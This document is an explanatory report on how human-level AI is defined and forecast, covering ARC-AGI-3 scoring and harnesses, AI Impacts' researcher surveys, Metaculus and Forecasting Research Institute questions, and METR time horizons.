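(1 × 1.00 + 2 × 1.15 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.64) / 21 = 31 per cent.

It completed two-thirds of the levels but gets less than a third of the marks. Another rule caps a game's score at the weighted share of levels completed, so even perfect play on the first four levels would earn at most 10/21, or 48 per cent. The total score is the average of all the game scores.

### Humans solve 100 per cent, but the average human scores 48

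ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) estimated from the records of play that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. Both figures can be true, because ARC Prize's describes people collectively and OpenAI's describes individuals.

The 100 per cent human score follows from how ARC Prize chose the games. It removed every game that fewer than two people could finish, so at least two people could finish each one that remains. This shows that the games are fair puzzles that some untrained people can solve, but not that any one person could solve them all.

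ARC Prize's published results show how often individuals fail. All ten people who tried one of the public games finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. People made 342 attempts at the public games and finished 145, or 42 per cent. In the average game, more than half of those who tried it failed to finish, so a typical participant who attempted all 25 could expect to finish about 11.

OpenAI's 48 per cent is somewhat higher than 42 per cent because people who fail to finish a game still earn credit for the levels they complete. But some people who finish lose marks for using more actions than the standard. Someone who completed every level with 40 per cent more actions would score 51 per cent.

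ARC Prize's figures suggest that OpenAI's estimate for people is about right, although OpenAI had a motive to make it low because its model had just done badly. The average person would probably do worse on the private games, which ARC Prize says are much harder.

The forum critic momom2 accuses ARC Prize of choosing its rules to guarantee high human scores, and calls the comparison between 100 per cent for humans and under 1 per cent for AI "basically p-hacking". The charge is partly fair, because at launch ARC Prize compared the success of the best few out of ten people with the average performance of a machine. But the critic goes too far in saying that the score is close to a yes-or-no test of matching the best human. The standard is now the median player who finished the level, and performance below that standard earns partial credit.

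But that median can come from very few people. In one public game, only 2 of 12 participants completed the final level, which carries the most weight, and the slower of the two set the standard for it. The comparison becomes more selective as levels get harder, so "human-level" here ranges from a typical member of the public on easy levels to one of the best two in a dozen on the hardest.

### From 0.5 to 99.9 per cent in six months

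At the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50 per cent under the revised rules. Scores then rose quickly:

| Model | Date | Software around the model | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
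| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI's features | 99.9% |

The last two rows are for the same model and differ because ARC Prize ran it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and manages its memory. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It keeps any notes the model writes but discards its private reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer, in this case OpenAI, designed for it. It preserves the private reasoning and summarises the history when it gets too long.

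OpenAI had complained in July that the standard setup made GPT-5.6 Sol work out the game again at every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. With the reasoning preserved and the history summarised, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

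ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of harnesses, because one can greatly raise a model's score on one unfamiliar game without helping on another. In early tests, researchers at Duke University built a harness around three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on games they hadn't seen. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one of these, but stayed at 0.0 per cent on another. OpenAI's features have a wider purpose, since the company also uses them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool.

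The right figure for comparing one company's model with another's is 62.7 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. On that same harness, the gain was from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

For comparing a machine with a person, though, 99.9 per cent seems fairer. The people in San Francisco remembered what they had been thinking before each move, and nobody would test human intelligence by erasing a player's thoughts every few seconds. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defends the Standard harness by arguing that a future AGI should be able to decide what to write down. That is a reasonable requirement for an AGI, but the human players didn't have to meet it.

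The choice of harness also matters less than it first appears. Even with the Standard harness, Astra scored higher than OpenAI's estimate for the average person, and on harder games. With OpenAI's features, it also outperformed the players who set the standard. At its highest reasoning setting, it took fewer actions than they did on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected machines to still need more actions than people, even when they could finish the games. It now says that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

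It is harder to say how much of this is general learning. Keeping the games private stops a developer from training a model on the answers, but not from training it on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize thinks something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, intentionally or not. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the numbers that ARC's files assign to colours, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. The foundation made the private ARC-AGI-3 games unlike the public ones partly for this reason.

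Cost isn't part of the score, but ARC Prize publishes it. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus a $5 bonus for finishing. If people finish 42 per cent of the games they try, it paid them about $35 per finished game. On these figures, Astra is well above human level at finishing games in few moves, but about ten times too expensive to replace the players.

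ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It cautions that the puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Each game has fixed rules and a definite way to win, but someone starting a new job has to deal with changing instructions and colleagues who disagree about the goal.

The ten-area test gives a rough idea of how narrow this kind of success is. Hendrycks and colleagues place the ARC puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, which is worth ten points, and GPT-5 already had seven. A model with perfect on-the-spot reasoning that otherwise matched GPT-5 would score only 60 per cent, compared with GPT-5's 57.

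## The survey of AI researchers that asked about full automation in two ways

ARC-AGI-3 and the ten-area test compare machines with people as they are now. Writers who want a date at which machines will outdo people at everything usually turn to AI Impacts, led by the researcher Katja Grace, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Each time, it has asked some of them about tasks and others about occupations. The two questions should get almost the same answer, but the dates have been more than 50 years apart each time.

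### Every task, or every occupation

The first question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines as the point "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

The second question is about full automation of labour. It applies the same standard to jobs, so an occupation counts as automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people. Full automation arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable".

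Both questions are about feasibility rather than adoption, and both exclude anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They therefore resolve most of the ambiguity in "human-level", including about cost, but neither specifies which human workers the machines have to beat.

A roofer's job consists of tasks such as measuring, carrying, nailing and deciding what to do when it starts to rain. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the roofer's job and all the others too. HLMI therefore implies full automation. The reverse doesn't quite hold, because some tasks may not belong to any job. So a consistent person should accept, for any year t, that

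P(full automation by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

If the two dates differ at all, full automation should come first. In all four surveys it came second.

### Sixty-nine years apart

In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in the past year at one of five leading conferences or in a leading journal. It offered to pay them to take part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, 2,778 people did, or 15 per cent. AI Impacts randomly assigned each participant one version of most questions, and 1,714 answered the question about HLMI while 774 answered the one about full automation.

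This random assignment makes the survey an experiment on wording. Unusually excited or worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, but chance would spread them evenly between the two questions. A difference this large must therefore come from the questions or from what respondents read just before them.

The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. For full automation, the corresponding years were 2037 and 2116. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi called the survey "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

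The table gives the 50 per cent years from all four surveys. The last column shows the wait for full automation divided by the wait for HLMI, both counted from the year of the survey.

| Survey | Researchers | HLMI | Full automation | Gap | Ratio of waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
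| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

Some writers give 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 survey. AI Impacts initially published that figure, but later revised it to 2060 because of small changes to its code and data cleaning.

AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 19,874 invitations brought 2,052 replies, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The 56-year gap between the expected dates for HLMI and full automation is the smallest so far, but only because both dates have moved closer to the present. It is the largest in proportion, since the expected wait for full automation is now about four times the wait for HLMI.

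The researchers gave these answers 21 months before AI Impacts published them, and before OpenAI had released GPT-5 or GPT-6 Astra. Opinions can change a lot in that time. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the HLMI date came forward by 13 years. The 2042 date reflects what researchers thought at the end of 2024, and they may well think something different now.

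### How thousands of answers become one year

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to them, using a family of curves called gamma distributions, which start at zero and climb towards 100 per cent. It then averages everyone's curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to the event happening within t years, and there are N respondents, then

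F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

and the headline date is the point at which F(t) = 0.5.

That date need not match anybody's opinion. Suppose one researcher thinks HLMI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 10 years, and another thinks it has the same chance within 100. Each assumes that if it hasn't arrived yet, its chance of arriving in the next year is always the same. The first would then put the probability of HLMI within 26 years at 84 per cent, and the second would put it at 16. The average is 50 per cent, so the combined forecast gives HLMI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 26 years.

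AI Impacts also collects the pairs of probabilities and years in two ways. It gives half the respondents three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and asks for the years. It gives the other half three years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asks for the probabilities. Someone with settled views would give the same forecast either way. But in 2023, respondents asked for years gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 17 years, while those asked for probabilities gave it the same chance within 34 years.

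AI Impacts doesn't know which method is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight. Its well-known forecast of 2047 therefore falls between the two methods' results, about 2040 and about 2057. The difference between the methods is larger than the 13-year change that made the 2023 survey newsworthy. That change was still real, because even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, at 34 years, was sooner than the 37 years in the combined forecast of 2022.

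For full automation, asking about fixed years causes a further problem. If the last year in the question is 50 years away, and a respondent gives only 20 per cent by then, the fitted curve has to supply the 50 per cent year by itself. Imagine two researchers who both say 20 per cent within 50 years:

| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Curve reaches 50 per cent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
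| First researcher | 4% | 9% | 20% | Roughly 155 years |
| Second researcher | 1% | 4% | 20% | Roughly 100 years |

Their forecasts for the next two decades differ by a few percentage points, which is enough to put their dates half a century apart. Some of the distance to 2116 may come from the shape of the curve rather than the researchers' beliefs about the next century.

Respondents who named years directly seem to have been guessing in round numbers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 their median answers for full automation were 50 years for a 10 per cent chance, 100 years for a 50 per cent chance and 200 years for a 90 per cent chance.

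### Why full automation seems so far away

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, though they suggest several possibilities. The preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) has the fullest list.

Respondents' other answers count against the idea that they think of physical work when they hear "occupations" but not when they hear "tasks". In the same survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to wire a new house within 17 years. AI Impacts also asked the full-automation group to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91 people), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). No manual trade made the top five, so many AI researchers apparently expect work like their own to be automated later than manual trades.

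Another difference is that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". Researchers who fear a war or a worldwide ban on AI might therefore give a later date for full automation. But they would have to think such disruption quite likely for this to explain the survey result. Suppose full automation would have an 80 per cent chance of happening by 2116 if science were uninterrupted. To lower that to the survey's 50 per cent, disruption would have to prevent it in three out of every eight cases where it would otherwise have happened.

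A third possibility is that people read the second question as a question about adoption. "Full automation of labour" suggests a world in which nobody has a job, and that depends on laws, trade unions and customers as well as machines. The instructions rule this reading out, but AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) told respondents the questionnaire would take around 15 minutes, and those in a hurry may have missed the instructions. This misreading probably explains part of the gap.

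The order of the questions seems likely to matter more. Before the full-automation group is asked about "all occupations", it has to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, then think of one of the last jobs that would be and estimate a date for that too. The HLMI group isn't asked about specific jobs first, so its members can easily read "every task" and picture a very clever machine that can do most things.

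Automating all occupations is much harder than automating most of them. Suppose ten difficult occupations each have a 50 per cent chance of becoming automatable by 2047. If the chances were independent, the probability that all ten would be automatable by then would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. But the same advance could automate several jobs at once, so the true figure lies somewhere between 0.1 and 50 per cent. People who have just been thinking about the hardest job they can imagine will probably give a lower probability than people who haven't.

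A third set of answers fits this explanation. AI Impacts asked researchers what fraction of the distance to human level their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extending those answers forward gives a median of 19 years to human level in that area, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 years for full automation. Perhaps the researchers asked about HLMI mostly answered for the part of AI they know, without adding much time for the other parts.

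If so, neither date is the true expert opinion. People answering the HLMI question probably neglect the hardest tasks, and people answering the full-automation question may dwell on them too much. AI Impacts could check this by showing the same list of jobs to half the people who get the HLMI question. If their date moved from the 2040s towards 2100, the order of the questions would explain the difference.

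### Different definitions, similar dates

Very different definitions of human-level AI have sometimes led to surprisingly similar forecast dates. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013. The survey also used the term "high-level machine intelligence", which it defined as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

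That is a much lower standard than AI Impacts uses. It requires most professions instead of every task, and the machine only has to match people, whatever it costs. It is also ambiguous, since the typical human can't perform surgery. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant to compare a machine doing surgery with a typical surgeon.

Their median respondent gave even odds for some time around 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts' respondents gave 2047 a decade later for a far more difficult achievement. Anyone who put both surveys on one chart labelled "HLMI" would conclude that experts had hardly changed their minds, when in fact they had come to expect much more by the same date. (The two surveys also asked different people, so some of the change may be due to that.)

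*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which 296 researchers gave "human-level machine intelligence" a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, which was not significantly different from the 2016 result. But the survey has a similar problem, because it reworded or altered many of the original questions, according to AI Impacts.

Under a looser definition, some researchers say human-level AI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of those who replied, 22.3 per cent said it already existed, and another 43.7 per cent expected it within five years. The poll is small, and its respondents had seen nearly two more years of progress than those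 in the AI Impacts survey. But its definition also leaves out physical work, cost and the requirement to do every task, and each omission brings the date closer. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* and the forecasting site Metaculus use still other definitions.

### Who answers, and how their earlier forecasts have changed

About 85 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't take part. In the forum thread *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), one commenter suggested inviting 4,000 people at random and offering each a larger payment, perhaps $100, so that more would reply.

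AI Impacts answers part of this worry well. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95 per cent of the people who answered any question finished the survey. It also compared those who replied with those who didn't. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were somewhat less likely to reply, and those who did reply expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents. If everyone had replied, the survey would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date.

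The 2024 survey has a more serious omission. Portfolio reports that the survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds names. If these researchers share their employers' public expectations, including more of them would also make the forecast date earlier. None of this can explain the gap between the answers to the two questions, though, because the survey randomly assigned respondents to a question only after they had agreed to take part.

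None of the 50 per cent dates for HLMI or full automation has arrived yet, so nobody can score them. The forecasts for particular jobs are a little more informative. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn’t a great guide*, list some of the 2016 results, in which researchers expected AI to outdo people at driving trucks by 2027, retail work by 2031, writing bestsellers by 2049 and surgery by 2053. By 2023 researchers thought these dates were too early for truck driving, retail work and surgery, and too late for bestsellers, which they now expected by 2033 at the latest.

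The forecasts for narrow tasks and for AI as a whole have also moved in different directions. Grace and colleagues found that between 2016 and 2023, the forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks moved later, while the forecast for HLMI moved 14 years earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for the average task moved only one year earlier, while HLMI moved 13 years earlier and full automation 48. It is hard to think of a discovery that would bring the automation of every occupation 48 years closer but the average task only one. More likely, researchers have some basis for predicting when a machine will do a particular task, such as folding laundry, but very little for predicting when machines will do everything.

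In 2018 Grace called such forecasts weak evidence, and in the *FAQ* she says people should treat them as rough estimates.

### Citing "the experts"

When AI Impacts first published the 2059 date, Grace (2022) warned in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the date "biasedly" left out the answers about full automation. Other people tend to omit this warning when they cite the surveys.

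*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), for example, says that "the median expert answered 2061, and 10% answered 2026" when asked when AI will exceed human performance. The first date comes from the 2016 survey, although AI Impacts had published two newer ones by then, and it is the midpoint of an averaged curve, not the median expert's answer. The second half of the quotation seems to mistake a 10 per cent probability for 10 per cent of the researchers. The sentence also omits the 2136 date from other researchers, who were asked about occupations.

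*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* does better by giving both 2047 and 2116 and explaining that HLMI means doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Readers can then see that "experts expect human-level AI by 2047" fits the answers to one question but not to another that should have had the same answer.

The 10 per cent dates deserve more attention. In 2023 they were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation, only ten years apart, while the 50 per cent dates were 2047 and 2116. A government deciding whether to prepare for mass unemployment doesn't need to choose between the later dates if both groups of researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance that machines will be able to replace human workers by 2037.

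## Forecasting questions that define "general AI" differently

AI Impacts asked researchers two short questions that should have had the same answer, and received answers that were decades apart. Forecasting sites try to avoid such confusion with resolution criteria, the written conditions for judging whether an event has happened. But each question has its own criteria, so two forecasts for "general AI" may be about very different machines.

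Metaculus is a site where anyone can make forecasts and earn points for accuracy. In late October 2026, its median forecast was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first "general" one. A few months earlier, a panel of experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100.

### Three questions on one site

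The "weakly general" question opened in January 2020. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, called the same event simply AGI. The site also has a harder question about the "first general AI system", and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on a site where people bet with play money, gives its criteria in full. Each question has four conditions:

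| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
| Written test | Score 90% on sentences that require working out what a pronoun refers to | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on exam questions in 57 subjects |
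| Technical test | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions |
| Who could do all this | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some humans |

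Both questions require a single "unified" system, which should be able to, for example, explain its answer to an exam question or name the objects it sees while playing the game. This rules out a bundle of separate programs, each built for one of the tests.

The phrase "at least some humans" is a generous description of what one person can do. Many people can build a model car, but few could average 90 per cent on exams in 57 subjects, and fewer still could also solve the programming problems. As with Nilsson's employment test, the human standard makes the most sense if different people take different parts of the test.

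The oldest of the three questions compares a machine with particular people. Anthony (2016), in *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?*, imagines a two-hour exam in which three expert interviewers ask a machine and three graduate students the same questions. The students come from leading universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. The interviewers choose questions that favour the humans. Everyone can use the internet, and the marker doesn't know whose answers are whose. The machine achieves parity if it outscores at least two of the students. In November 2025 forecasters gave this a 96 per cent chance before 2040.

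Parity may be easier to reach than it sounds. If the questions cover all three subjects, each student has to answer many outside their own, which puts them at a disadvantage against a machine with broad knowledge. The exam also requires no physical work.

### Which condition will come last?

Current systems can almost certainly do well enough on the weak question's two written tests. In 2025, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing on the ten-area test. But the SAT condition also limits how many SAT exams can be in a system's training data, and a leading model could break that rule even with a perfect score. Its training data probably includes far more than ten, because developers train their models on much of the public internet, where old SAT exams are easy to find.

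*Montezuma's Revenge* is a harder case. GPT-6 Astra outplayed people at the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, but those games wait for the player to move. *Montezuma's Revenge* requires well-timed jumps over moving enemies. An attempt could also be expensive, and no customer needs the result. If a system chose an action 15 times a second, 100 hours of play would require 5.4 million choices, which would cost $54,000 at one cent each.

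*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. A machine's strengths can also count against it here. If a judge asked it to multiply two nine-digit numbers, an instant answer would give it away. Developers have little reason to train an assistant to hide such abilities or to deny being an AI.

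Still, *Montezuma's Revenge* will probably be the last requirement met, because passing a Turing test would bring a developer much more attention. A trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it partly because of the game and partly because one unified system must meet every requirement.

The first general AI system will probably meet the model Ferrari condition last. The written tests are probably within reach, although old tests can contain mistakes. If the answer key were wrong for 30 per cent of the questions in one subject, a system that answered every question correctly would score 70 per cent in that subject and fail. The two-hour Turing test is harder. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), a separate question about a similar test, had a median of March 2029 in August 2025.

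Robots still struggle with ordinary housework. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* mentions that Metaculus forecasters expected a reliable, general household robot in mid-2032. A robot could build the model Ferrari sooner, since one success is enough, but it would have to handle many small parts and assemble them in the right order.

Neither question strictly requires anyone to run the tests, since a "confident credible statement" from the developer that its system could pass them would also count. If people dispute whether a system meets the weak question's criteria, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote.

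### Later, then earlier again

The forecasts for both questions moved later between 2025 and the summer of 2026, then moved back:

| When forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 (approximate) | | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | |
| June 2026 | | November 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

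The forecast for the weak question had moved much further before this. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a predicted date about 25 years earlier than the one predicted in early 2020. When a Manifold user later created the market on weak AGI, the Metaculus date was 18 October 2025, which has now passed.

Between August 2025 and July 2026 the weak date moved 16 months later, even though AI systems became much more capable. One possible reason is that nobody was attempting all the tests. Suppose that existing systems could already pass them, and that each month there was a 3 per cent chance of someone demonstrating it. Until someone did, the median wait would always be about 23 months, so the forecast date would move one month later each month. Over the 11 months between the two forecasts, this would account for at most 11 of the 16 months.

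It doesn't explain why the forecast date moved almost a year earlier between July and October. Outdated tests don't explain that either, since the Loebner contest was last held in 2019 and the SAT rule made as little sense in October as it had in July. Such problems can keep the forecast date later than the arrival of the ability it is meant to track, but they don't make it fluctuate.

A change of opinion about AI in general is a better explanation. The two questions have little in common except the Turing test and the "unified" rule, yet their dates moved in the same direction both times. New forecasters probably weren't the main cause, since the number of forecasters on the weak question rose only from 1,674 in August 2025 to about 1,800. The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September may have caused the second change, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

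The October forecast also put a 25 per cent chance on the weak system having arrived by 23 September 2026, a month before the forecast. The forecast can include past dates because the question resolves to the date on which a system's abilities first became public, even if the judgement comes later. Some forecasters may think that an existing system will turn out to qualify, although others may not have updated old forecasts.

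Metaculus forecasters also expect the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weak AGI. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the first "general" AI system. This date is rough, because only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. But the order is possible, since a superintelligent system might be unable to build a model car, as the "general" AI question requires.

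A tiny Manifold market on the opposite worry, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76 per cent chance that the first system to meet the harder Metaculus question's criteria would not deserve to be called AGI.

### What the expert panel was forecasting

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In the round of April and May 2026, it defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

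1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.
2. It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The definition compares machines with professionals as they performed in 2025, so its standard is fixed, unlike the one in OpenAI's charter, which can shift over time.

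The word "every" makes the definition very demanding, because a system that falls short in a single occupation doesn't qualify. The cost condition is looser. A system that cost $500 for work a person would do for $100 could still be AGI, though few employers would use it for routine work. AI Impacts' definition of HLMI, by contrast, requires machines to be cheaper than people.

A Forecasting Research Institute footnote instead describes the event as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Taken literally, that is stricter than beating the 90th percentile, since one professional in ten performs above that percentile.

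The panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would *agree* that AGI existed, and the year in which this would happen. They weren't asked directly when AGI would exist. If a system met the definition in 2045 but took five years to convince most of the panel, the correct answer would be 2050. The institute had previously corrected its report on another question about what panelists would say, as an update to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* explains.

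The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

The headline year of 2050 therefore doesn't mean that experts give AGI an even chance by then. Roughly,

P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent.

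The same calculation gives about 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065. An even chance overall requires a conditional probability of 62.5 per cent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065 and suggests a date of about 2057. This is a fairer date to compare with the Metaculus medians, which don't assume that AGI will arrive this century.

These results are only approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't necessarily give the median of what individual panelists believe. Imagine a panel of three:

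| Panelist | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Second | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Third | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| **Median** | **80%** | **50%** | **20%** |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40 per cent, but the median panelist gives only 20. With different answers, multiplying the medians could give too low a figure instead. The institute would need each panelist's pair of answers to calculate the true figure.

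### An automated coder instead

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts a narrower event: the arrival of an "automated coder", which exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his forecast by a similar amount. In a later update, the group said its forecasts had become slightly earlier again.

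AI could reach the milestone while the engineers are still useful. Suppose a company's engineers produce 100 units of software a month without AI, AI produces 150 without them, and together they produce 500. If the company had to give up either the engineers or AI, it would give up the engineers. But it would then lose 70 per cent of its output, so in practice it would keep them.

The original forecasting model relied on a measure called the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

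1. METR estimates how long a human expert takes to do each task in its collection.
2. An AI agent attempts the tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task for a human.
4. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

A curve of this kind can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a human takes, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 16 hours and b = 1, the agent would succeed at 94 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 64-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon would be four hours.

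The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. An agent with a 16-hour horizon might finish a 16-hour task in 20 minutes. The forecasts use METR's results on coding, which don't show how well a system would do a lawyer's job.

Forecasting an automated coder from this trend requires an assumption about how long a horizon it would need. If it needs 2,000 hours, about a year of human work, the horizon would have to double seven times from 16 hours. That would take 28 months if it doubled every four months, and just over four years if it doubled every seven. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so this calculation starts where the data becomes poor.

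Estimates for the same model also depend on the choice of tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a new set of tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent. This made the measured improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 2.4 to 3.6 times as large. METR notes that the new doubling rate is within the old estimate's margin of error. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* lists the switch to these figures among its reasons for moving its forecasts earlier, so part of that change came from better measurement of older models.

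### Disagreements about definitions and about pace

| Event | Human comparison | Latest forecast | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Typical college-educated person | September 2027 | Four tests, one unified system, no cost limit |
| Automated coder, Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project) | An AI company's software engineers | Mid-2028, or slightly earlier | The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI |
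| First general AI system (Metaculus) | At least some humans | November 2030 | Four tests, including physical assembly; no cost limit |
| Human-machine parity (Anthony) | Two of three graduate students | 96% before 2040 | Assumes that someone runs the two-hour exam |
| AGI, superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 | Assumes arrival before 2100 (80% likely); costs at most five times human labour |
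| AGI, experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same | 2050 | The same |

Different definitions explain some of the differences between the forecasts. The two Metaculus dates are more than three years apart, even though many of the same people probably answered both questions. The gap is much larger between parity, with a 96 per cent chance before 2040, and the panel's AGI, with roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039. A forecaster can consistently expect a machine to beat two students in a two-hour exam long before it can do nearly all the work of every desk job.

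Forecasters also disagree about when the same event will happen. Lifland expects an automated coder later than Kokotajlo does, and AI Futures Project attributes much of this gap to a "pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents is heading. Kokotajlo also thinks an automated coder may not need a very long time horizon at first, because it could improve quickly enough to be ready for longer tasks by the time they came up. Lifland says he doesn't fully understand this argument.

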